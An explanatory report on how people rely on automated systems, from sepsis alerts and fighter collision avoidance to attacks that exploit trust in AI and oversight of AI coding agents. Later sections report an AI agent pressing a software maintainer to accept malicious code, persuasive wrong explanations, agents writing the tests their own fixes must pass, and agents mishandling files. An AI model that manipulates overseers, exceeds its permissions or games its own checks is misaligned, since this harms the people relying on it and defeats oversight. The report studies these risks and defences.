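In two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of the sepsis cases. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, so clinicians checked about four patients for each case, half as many as in the Michigan test of Epic's first version. TREWS also caught a far larger share of the cases, but the two tests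 used different patients and different definitions of sepsis.

The 89% measures acceptance because it shows that clinicians used the system as its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether they trusted it in the right cases. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and readers can use the published counts to separate the true alerts from the false ones.

| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | Number | Clinician confirmed sepsis |
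|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis by later criteria | about 7,590 | 5,388 (71%) |
| Patient did not | about 20,650 | 5,256 (25%) |

Clinicians therefore accepted 71% of the right alerts and rejected 75% of the wrong ones. About half of the patients they confirmed did not meet the later criteria, though some of these confirmations may still have been correct, since experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records. A hospital that tracked only how often clinicians used the page (89%) would not detect wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted alerts.

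Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why clinicians used TREWS. All of them preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

None of the 20 fully understood how TREWS worked, and some thought it checked readings against fixed limits, as the old alert had. They were still willing to use it. They had watched it handle different patients, heard colleagues recommend it and seen studies of its accuracy. They could also question the developers and ask for changes. They saw the diagnosis as their own, and one emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

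One of the changes they asked for was to have TREWS alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Doctors want to confirm an alert at the bedside, and they have nothing to confirm if it comes before any symptoms. The change probably made the alerts more believable, but it also gave up some of the early warning the system was meant to provide.

Even at these hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert when they had received many in the previous 24 hours. Emergency staff and recent users of the system were more likely to evaluate one. Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to clinicians' part in its design. That is plausible, but TREWS also raised fewer false alerts, and the two effects are hard to separate. The interviews also cover only 20 people at one hospital where the system had already been accepted.

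### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 5.1 points. The relative difference was 18.7%. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients.

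Nobody decided at random which alerts clinicians would confirm promptly, and the two groups may have differed in other ways:

- A patient with obvious sepsis is easy to confirm. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients who lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill, and such patients may be more likely to die whatever the alert does.
- Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may go unanswered because the care team is small or overwhelmed. Patients on such a ward could do worse with or without an alert.
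- A team that confirms alerts quickly may also be quick with everything else.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for the patients' symptoms and severity of illness, among other things, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Both groups were in hospitals with TREWS, so the study compares prompt responses with late or missing ones. Even with perfect adjustment, it would not show how many patients would have died without the system.

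Other publications have made the result sound firmer than it is. Mirugwe calls the study a trial. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, states that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on the alerts, and cites this as evidence that such a system can improve patients' outcomes. The Freethink article's headline describes the system as proven effective, although the article explains why the researchers claimed only an association.

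To find out whether an alert saves lives, researchers would have to choose at random which patients or wards get it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, includes one such trial, at a single hospital in Thailand. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not that it prevents deaths. Of the 11 studies in the review, only 3 measured the effects of using an alert, while the rest measured just its accuracy.

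*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, an earlier analysis, combined 36 studies and estimated that sepsis alerts of all kinds reduce the risk of death by 29%. Only six of the studies were randomised, and the analysis used the results of the other 30 as its starting point. The estimate is therefore open to some of the same doubts as the TREWS study.

### A system that takes the controls

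Sepsis alerts leave the decision to the clinician, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up or passed out because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in F-16 fighters, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

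Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why this wasn't enough. Pilots trusted the warnings less because they often came when there was no danger. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

Warnings have worked better in airliners. NBAA (2026), the trade association for business aviation, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in airline crashes into terrain over two decades, though other safety improvements probably contributed. Airliners also have two pilots and rarely turn hard enough to make anyone pass out, so somebody can nearly always respond. NBAA is now surveying business pilots about what affects their compliance with these warnings.

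The engineers who designed Auto-GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it was the system's purpose, because pilots can switch the system off. If it interfered with low flying in combat or training, they would probably do so, and it could then not prevent any crashes.

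The engineers ran test flights to find out what pilots would count as interference. Pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers measured this limit in seconds before impact, whereas earlier designers had used height above the ground. Time is the better measure because a pilot in a steep, fast dive has much less time before impact at a given height than a pilot in a shallow descent.

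These flights gave the engineers what they call a *nuisance budget*, the time between the moment when pilots would no longer object to a takeover and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. If pilots object to any takeover more than a second and a half before that last moment, for example, the system has a second and a half to act. In that time, Auto-GCAS levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

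As with TREWS, Auto-GCAS's designers made the system more acceptable by having it act later. It could act late because a computer can fly the same hard pull-up every time. A late sepsis alert still depends on a busy person to read it, examine the patient and order treatment.

### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and its pull-up, which was the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of takeover, so the pilots knew when to expect it.

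Test pilots are unusual users because they know the engineers and have seen the system work many times, so researchers went on to study pilots who fly F-16s in ordinary service. They wanted to find out what leads pilots to trust the system too little or too much. The team visited bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first year of interviews.

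In an online survey of 142 operational pilots, trust in the collision avoidance system was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used data from 142 such pilots to test a standard model of technology acceptance. Pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use had a weaker connection to use, through its effect on how useful pilots thought the system was. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether pilots use a system because they find it useful or come to find it useful by using it.

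### The pilots it saved

In the latest count available, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier release from the laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, listed 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The Air Force also began using the system in its F-35 fighters in 2019.

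One of the rescues is on video. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard recalls turning hard while watching the instructor's aircraft. The pilot then lost consciousness, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts this as the fourth confirmed save.

We can be much more confident that Auto-GCAS saved this pilot than that TREWS saved any particular patient. The pilot was unconscious and seconds from hitting the ground, and nothing else was about to intervene. A patient whose alert goes unanswered may still recover, for example because another nurse notices the fever an hour later.

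The count of eleven rescues gives no number of flights, of unwanted takeovers or of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The eleven rescues do not show how close the system has come to that goal.

### When rejecting a warning is reasonable

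A nurse who ignores a true alert about an untreated patient has under-relied on the system. But she could not have known the alert was true, and a habit of ignoring alerts can be reasonable even if it sometimes leads to this mistake.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore a sepsis alert depends on how long a response takes and how often it helps. Suppose that checking a flagged patient takes five minutes. At the rate found in the 2021 Michigan test, staff would check 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert could speed up, which would take a little over three hours. That might be worthwhile on a quiet ward, but on a busy one staff could do more good by spending the time on patients the nurses already know are in trouble.

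The reason for a rejection also matters. A doctor who examines a flagged patient, finds another cause for the fever and dismisses the alert is using information that the system lacks. She may be wrong, but the hospital wants her to make this kind of judgement. At the TREWS hospitals, however, clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the patients' symptoms. The time of day is a poor guide to whether a patient has sepsis, so these extra dismissals are better evidence of under-reliance, perhaps because the later shifts were busier.

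The same reasoning applies to pilots. If Auto-GCAS often seized the controls during low-level attacks, a pilot could sensibly switch it off, since an unexpected climb might expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Once testing has shown that it rarely interferes, leaving it on has almost no downside, and a pilot who still switches it off out of dislike for automation takes a risk for no benefit.

Managers who see a low response rate therefore need to find out whether the alerts are poor or whether people are dismissing good alerts for reasons unrelated to the patient. If the alerts are poor, managers should improve or remove the system. Telling nurses to trust it would only discourage the scepticism they have learned, which protects against the system's errors. If the alerts are good, more staff at night or better training may help.

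### Raising acceptance without raising reliability

Several of the things that won clinicians over to TREWS could have won them over to a worse system. A department head can recommend a poor alarm, and its developers can be friendly and quick to answer questions. Personal experience is more closely tied to accuracy, but clinicians learn from it slowly. A false alert is usually obvious within hours, whereas a doctor may see a missed case as just another sick patient, with nothing to remind her that there was no alert.

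If a hospital persuaded its staff to act on every alert from the first version of Epic's model, without improving the model, they would on the Michigan figures act on alerts for 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis. Staff who gave antibiotics without checking would be accepting wrong alerts, much as doctors in the diagnostic experiments accepted wrong answers, and would expose these patients to side effects for no benefit.

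Patients without an alert could suffer more, because staff who trust an alarm may take its silence as reassurance. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of dependence, and one had seen coworkers follow a tool's directions and stop assessing patients. At Michigan, alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 183 patients, while 1,709 patients with sepsis had no alert. If misplaced reassurance delayed treatment for 11% of the patients without an alert, it would harm as many patients as the alerts could help.

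A more reliable system can offset many more such lapses. If Auto-GCAS really prevents 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous dives before they crashed as often as they did without it. This assumes the additional dives are like those the engineers designed the system for. Pilots who fly lower and harder because they feel protected may get into situations where even the hardest pull-up comes too late.

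Lyons and colleagues worried that a pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always save her may fly more aggressively, using the arrows on the display to judge how close to the ground she can go. The system is for pilots who are disoriented or unconscious, and its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The researchers called for further study. The number of saves doesn't show whether pilots are taking more risks, because it would include any pilot who flew too low out of trust in the system and was then rescued.

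## Attacks that work through the person's trust in the system

In the mammography experiment, researchers planted wrong suggestions to see whether radiologists would notice. An attacker can do the same to cause harm, and a team that accepts the suggestions may fail even though its passwords, encryption and firewalls all work. Attackers can also damage people's trust in the system so that people ignore its good advice. Or they can deceive an operator or insider who can approve actions or change the system.

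Security researchers have paid little attention to such attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on inputs altered to mislead AI models and found only nine that dealt in any depth with the people who use the models. The search relied on keywords and automatic text comparison, so it may have missed some papers, but the share would be small even if it missed many.

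### Where a team is exposed

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that attackers profit from the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. He names four targets:

- *Intent.* People give AI agents goals in ordinary language, which the agents have to interpret. A security agent with the goal of reducing the number of alerts may silence one that mattered, and an attacker can exploit this.
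- *Evidence.* Supervisors often see a summary of the records instead of the records themselves. If an attacker can influence what the summary includes or omits, the supervisor is judging a false picture.
- *Delegated authority.* An agent that can block users or change firewall rules is worth more to an attacker than one that only writes reports.
- *Human comprehension.* A supervisor under time pressure may approve a fluent, urgent recommendation without the facts she would need to judge it.

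Dykstra argues that delegating work people cannot fully check is riskier with software than with human colleagues, because organisations have built up protections around human colleagues over centuries. A colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, works at a pace that reviewers can follow, and often admits to being unsure. An AI agent writes equally fluently whether or not it has good grounds for what it writes. Outsiders can also steer it by influencing the documents it reads, which is often easier than deceiving an experienced employee. The person who relies on the agent may then pass on the deception without dealing with the attacker.

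Dykstra's analysis is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it cannot show which of the four targets matters most. But it helps explain why testing the model alone is not enough. The model may work as designed while its supervisor approves something she would have refused if she had seen the original records.

### The 1,000 cases under attack

The hypothetical reviewer of 1,000 yes-or-no answers illustrates how corrupted advice can reduce a team's accuracy. Normally the AI gets 950 right, and she accepts 98% of the right answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. If an attacker raises the number of wrong answers from 50 to 200 and she reviews as before, she accepts 784 of the 800 right answers and rejects 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so the team gets 844 right. Under the same attack, a more cautious reviewer who accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones would get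 920 right (760 + 160).

| Correct answers per 1,000 | Normal use (50 wrong answers from the AI) | Under attack (200 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 950 | 800 |
| Person alone | 875 | 875 |
| Trusting reviewer with AI | 946 | 844 |
| Cautious reviewer with AI | 942.5 | 920 |

Under attack, the trusting reviewer does worse than she would without AI. The cautious reviewer gets 3.5 fewer answers right per 1,000 than the trusting reviewer in normal use, but 76 more during the attack. If some batches of 1,000 are normal and others are under attack, the cautious reviewer gets more right overall once attacks affect more than about one batch in 23. She also does better without an attack if the AI becomes slightly less accurate, starting at about 57 wrong AI answers per 1,000, only seven more than normal.

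However, a reviewer cannot reject 80% of wrong advice just by deciding to be careful. In the original example, she would have known the answer to only 20 of the 50 questions that the AI normally gets wrong, so to reject 40 she needs information from somewhere else. The 3.5 lost answers do not include the time and money needed to get that information.

The example also spreads the wrong answers across all the cases, whereas an attacker may care about only one patient or one target. Altering a single answer would hardly change the team's average. The attack's success then depends on whether the person accepts that answer, and at these rates the trusting reviewer would accept it 70% of the time and the cautious one 20%.

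### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

People may judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this with more than 200 participants, who made decisions using AI recommendations and explanations. Some recommendations were wrong and came with explanations designed to make them believable. Participants reported nearly the same trust in these recommendations as in correct ones with ordinary explanations.

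Explanations that resembled expert writing kept trust highest. Participants were more vulnerable on harder tasks. They were also more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law, perhaps because a reader can check a step in a calculation on the page but has to look up a medical fact. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI a lot were more vulnerable.

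The main measure was reported trust, which can differ from reliance. But the dermatology study of CORA points to the same conclusion. Doctors in that study often deferred to wrong answers that seemed well sourced, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. A hospital that adds explanations to help its doctors judge an AI system therefore also gives an attacker something to tamper with.

### When trust makes people most vulnerable

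Fan and colleagues (2025) present a framework for how trust changes over a series of decisions. A person decides whether to rely on the AI based on its past performance, her confidence in herself, the risk, the difficulty of the task and the time available. She then judges how well the AI did, which affects whether she relies on it next time. An attack that causes obvious errors may therefore fail because she stops following the AI.

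The researchers explored this in a computer simulation with no human participants. A simulated person and an AI worked through ten tasks, and the attacker could corrupt the AI's advice on any of them. The AI was right 80% of the time without an attack, and the person was right 90% of the time on her own. She had a reliance score that started at 0.8. While it stayed at 0.7 or above she used the AI's answer, and below that she answered for herself. After each task, the new score was a weighted average:

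new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest assessment

Attacks did the most damage when they hit two of the ten tasks. With more attacks, the harm levelled off or fell because the simulated person had stopped relying on the AI. Two attacks did more harm when they were far apart than when they were consecutive, because correct answers in between rebuilt her trust. She was most vulnerable at the start, when she trusted the AI by default, and after her trust had recovered. She was also more vulnerable if she needed less confidence before relying on the AI, or if her own judgement was poor.

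These results follow partly from the rules and settings that the researchers chose. They made trust fall after bad results and recover after good ones, and they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the system and could not mislead the person's own judgement. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that the latest result has the most influence on trust, but the simulation gives 80% of the weight to earlier trust. If trust depends only on performance, the assessment of 0.3 that the researchers used for attacked tasks lowers the trust score from 0.8 to 0.70. That is exactly the threshold, so a slightly different setting could change what the simulated person does next.

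Evidence from real people is mixed. Fan and colleagues (2026) found that trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little from one task to the next, although it fell when people repeatedly noticed deception. But participants in Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment followed an AI nearly as much after seeing its mistakes. If that is typical, frequent attacks may not lower trust enough to stop working. A team should therefore not count on its members to become suspicious in time, and should not stop checking after a run of correct answers.

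### Driving people away from good advice

In the simulation, losing trust did little harm because the person was more accurate than the AI, which is often not the case. In the 1,000-case example, an attacker who persuades the reviewer to ignore a sound system reduces the team's correct answers by 71 (from 946 to 875) without altering any of the AI's output. Corrupting 150 of the AI's answers lowers the team's total by 102, so persuading the reviewer would do about 70% as much damage.

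A team that suspects an attack risks either switching off a sound system or continuing to use a compromised one. If the system is sound, switching it off loses 71 correct answers per 1,000. If it is giving 200 wrong answers per 1,000, switching it off gains the trusting reviewer 31 correct ones. On her figures, she would do better alone once the AI gave more than about 155 wrong answers per 1,000, but she cannot tell from a rumour or one conspicuous error whether the system has passed that rate.

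The team therefore needs a quick way to check whether the system still works, such as a set of cases with known answers that staff can run through it. Passing would show that the system's general accuracy had not collapsed, but it would not rule out tampering, because a fault might affect only particular inputs. Staff also need to know who can declare a system unsafe and how to confirm that the warning is genuine. Otherwise a false warning could do as much harm as a real attack.

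### Deceiving operators and insiders

An attacker who persuades an operator to approve an action may not need to interfere with the AI, and AI can now do some of the persuading. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) with the University of Oxford. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI, without being told which it was.

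Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

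The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

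Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up on donations after about four and a half months found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

The study does not show how easily an AI could deceive a trained operator. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers about policy or a small donation, and nobody risked a job or a patient's life. An operator may have colleagues to consult and rules that forbid the recommended action. But persuasion that fades over months can still lead her to approve something during the conversation. A compulsory pause before serious approvals would give her time to check, but the study tested neither this nor training in how to resist persuasion.

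AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example from outside persuasion experiments. During a cyber test in July 2026, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of an external software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

### A simulated team that tests its members

A team can also look for members who are already working against it, knowingly or not. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) simulated a surveillance team in which driverless ground vehicles took pictures, an AI agent classified them, and a human analyst helped when the AI was unsure. An attacker could take over a vehicle, tamper with the AI or manipulate the analyst. Their defence, also called DASH, gives members *bait tasks*, which look like normal work but have answers the command centre already knows.

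Each member's trust score depends mainly on how often its answers agree with those of the others. When the score drops below 0.3, the command centre issues a bait task. A member that passes regains full trust. If a member fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

Under heavy attack, the defended team succeeded in its mission many times more often than the undefended team, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of about 80%, eight times the undefended team's. The detailed results give about 70% at the highest attack rate, and the conclusion gives about 60%, with the undefended team below 10% in both. The 80% figure may come from a separate test with a lower attack rate but more vulnerable members.

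That separate test also gives an idea of what the bait tasks contributed.

| Simulated team | Approximate mission success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 10% |
| Trust scores and repairs only | 20% |
| The same, with shared information and help from the analyst | 60% |
| The same, with bait tasks as well (DASH) | over 80% |

Sharing information and consulting the analyst made the largest difference, and the bait tasks added about 20 percentage points. Wan and colleagues estimate the running overhead of DASH at 20–30% in general, and at about 50% over the undefended team when members were most vulnerable.

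In the main tests, the researchers assumed that an attempted attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. If real analysts are easier to deceive, DASH may do worse. They also assumed that nobody could compromise the command centre, which has the right answers and decides whom to trust. They plan tests with real vehicles and operators, but no person has yet worked in such a team.

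The trust score has weaknesses. When the AI and the analyst agree, both their scores rise, even if they are making the same mistake. The score also falls slowly. By the published formula, a member that started with full trust and never agreed with the others would complete about 23 tasks before triggering a bait task. A tampered AI that makes mistakes only on certain images could still pass the bait task, unless the task happened to include such an image.

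Bait tasks can also flag honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 analysts are compromised and always fail, while the honest ones get 10% of bait tasks wrong because the images are difficult. If each analyst gets one bait task, 99 honest analysts and 10 compromised ones would fail, so about nine in ten failures would be honest mistakes. DASH replaces an analyst after a wrong answer, which would be unfair and expensive at that rate. A real team would do better to investigate each failure before replacing anyone, and to use bait tasks that a competent person almost never gets wrong.

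### Checking through a second channel

A second source of information protects against the widest range of attacks, because it can expose a wrong answer whether the cause is a tampered model, a false document or a persuasive stranger. For example, a doctor can compare the AI's description of a scan with the scan itself, and an operator who receives an urgent request can call the sender back on a number she already has.

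A second source is a poor check if the same fault or attack can affect both, as with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile. In Dykstra's software example, an AI agent repairs a fault and then writes the tests that its own repair must pass. Dykstra recommends "decoupled evidence", meaning evidence that does not depend on the system whose work it supports.

Asking the AI to explain itself fails this test. Fan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users could request AI-generated explanations to check whether an answer made sense. But in their study a year later, a convincing explanation kept trust high when the answer was wrong. An explanation can still be useful if it leads the user to a fact she can look up elsewhere.

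After the AISI incident, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). A second approver adds little if she relies on the same record as the first. This was also a danger in the reviews of the Minab target.

Time is the main obstacle. A crew with a minute to decide, like the one that shot down the Tornado, can use a second channel only if that channel is ready in advance. People who can't check everything can check the decisions where an error would do the most harm and a random selection of the others. The random checks make it harder for an attacker to predict which answers will go unchecked.

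### Evidence of origin

A digital signature can show who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature would protect against an attacker who rewrites an AI system's explanation on its way to the user's screen, a danger Fan and colleagues describe. Similar records can show which supplier made a software component and which data a developer used to train a model.

But a message with a valid signature can still be false. If an attacker corrupts a model before it answers, the signature will correctly confirm that the wrong answer came from that model. A deceived employee can also sign a harmful request. Organisations therefore need to check a message's content as well as its signature.

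Missing evidence of origin is ambiguous too. The Tornado was friendly, but its silent identification equipment counted against it. A hospital that rejected every unsigned message could miss a genuine warning when its signing system failed. It is safer to check the message in another way if there is time.

Telling people that a message comes from an AI may not protect them much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A label may be more useful to the organisation, which can require extra checks before anyone acts on a request from an AI agent.

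### Monitoring

Monitoring a small sample of answers can reveal a broad attack quickly if someone knows the right answers. In the 1,000-case example, suppose a team checks 50 of the AI's answers at random and investigates if at least six are wrong. At the AI's normal error rate of 5%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time. If an attack has raised the error rate to 20%, the check would trigger one about 95% of the time.

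This works less well when the correct answer only becomes known later, as with cancers that appear two years after a scan. It also does little against an attack on a single case. If one of 1,000 answers is corrupt, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. Such a case needs to be checked through a second channel before anyone acts on it.

A team also can't rely on people to report that someone is deceiving them. Participants in the persuasion study mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims, so an absence of complaints would not have shown that the claims were accurate.

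Monitoring also has to be fast enough to prevent harm. In its July test, AISI detected unusual network traffic only after the agent had acted, though it then stopped all test runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It is now adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a test. AISI also acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had been close and had depended on human vigilance.

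### Accountable partial understanding

None of these protections gives a supervisor a complete understanding of an AI system, and Dykstra thinks that no one should expect it. He proposes what he calls *accountable partial understanding*, in which people make clear what they understand, what they don't, and who is responsible for the difference. He sets six conditions:

- The organisation states what its understanding covers and which assumptions it rests on.
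- People can inspect the evidence.
- Someone is responsible for the decision.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- The people concerned can act on what they know, for instance by stopping or reversing an action.
- The organisation keeps all this up to date as the system changes.

A doctor approving an AI-recommended treatment might need to see the test results behind the recommendation, know which kinds of patient the system has not been tested on, and be able to withdraw the order. With these safeguards, an attacker would have to mislead her about more than the recommendation itself. She would not need to understand the model's internal calculations, which few doctors could.

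Dykstra suggests testing such arrangements by checking how well claims connect to their evidence, and by measuring how long an organisation takes to withdraw a conclusion after an assumption behind it has failed. The target record of the Minab school would have done badly on the second test, since it was reportedly still uncorrected years after an analyst noted the change.

The proposal does not yet have experimental support. More documentation takes time, and an organisation could complete every form without anyone reading the evidence. Dykstra warns that human oversight can become "an accountability ritual". Researchers could test whether his conditions prevent this by planting false claims in the material that supervisors receive and comparing how many the supervisors catch with and without the additional evidence.

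## People who supervise AI software agents

When an AI system only gives advice, a wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it. A software agent edits files, runs commands and contacts other services by itself, so a mistake may take effect before anyone notices it. The person in charge therefore has to supervise the agent's actions as well as check the finished work.

Checking an agent's finished work can't replace supervising its actions. A developer who reads every line an agent wrote can't tell from the code whether the agent deleted a folder or copied a password while working.

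### One task from request to release

An engineer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to fix a fault that lets customers use a discount code twice. The agent proposes a plan and works through it. In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped for approval before every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When it finishes, the agent opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

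| The agent's action | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reads the checkout code and its settings | A password in the settings may reach an outside service, and nobody can call it back |
| Changes three files | The engineer can restore any version she has saved |
| Installs a software package and runs tests | Usually harmless, but either step can run code that she has not seen |
| Corrects past orders in the live database | Staff can recover the old records only from a backup |
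| Opens a pull request | A colleague can reject it |
| Releases the fix after the merge | Engineers can withdraw the code, but customers may already have paid wrong prices |

An engineer can prevent irreversible harm only by stopping the action before the agent takes it, but the approval prompt may not give enough information to do that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effects.

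### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let its agent, Claude Code, run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

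Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 0.8% of these actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower.

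In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. In auto mode, the new default, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user.

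Surveys of developers who use various agents also find that many approve actions without much thought. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more access.

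In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how closely they review an agent's code with how closely they review its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Neither survey had a representative sample, and both rely on self-reports.

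### Complacency or a move to monitoring

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands they are asked to approve may be harmless. As with wrong advice, the important measure is how often people reject dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks much like alert fatigue, though boredom with a paid task may explain some of it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better at work.

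The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed only 6 of the 143 that people caught while clicking through prompts, so using both checks in this test would have raised the total only slightly, to 943.

Anthropic suggests a more favourable explanation for why experienced users approve fewer actions individually: they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would account for the rise in interruptions. This can be sensible, because a person who follows the whole run may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task even when each command looks reasonable by itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

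But the interruption figures could have other causes:

- Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.
- A new user who dislikes an action can reject it at the prompt. Someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt, so more interruptions need not mean more attention.
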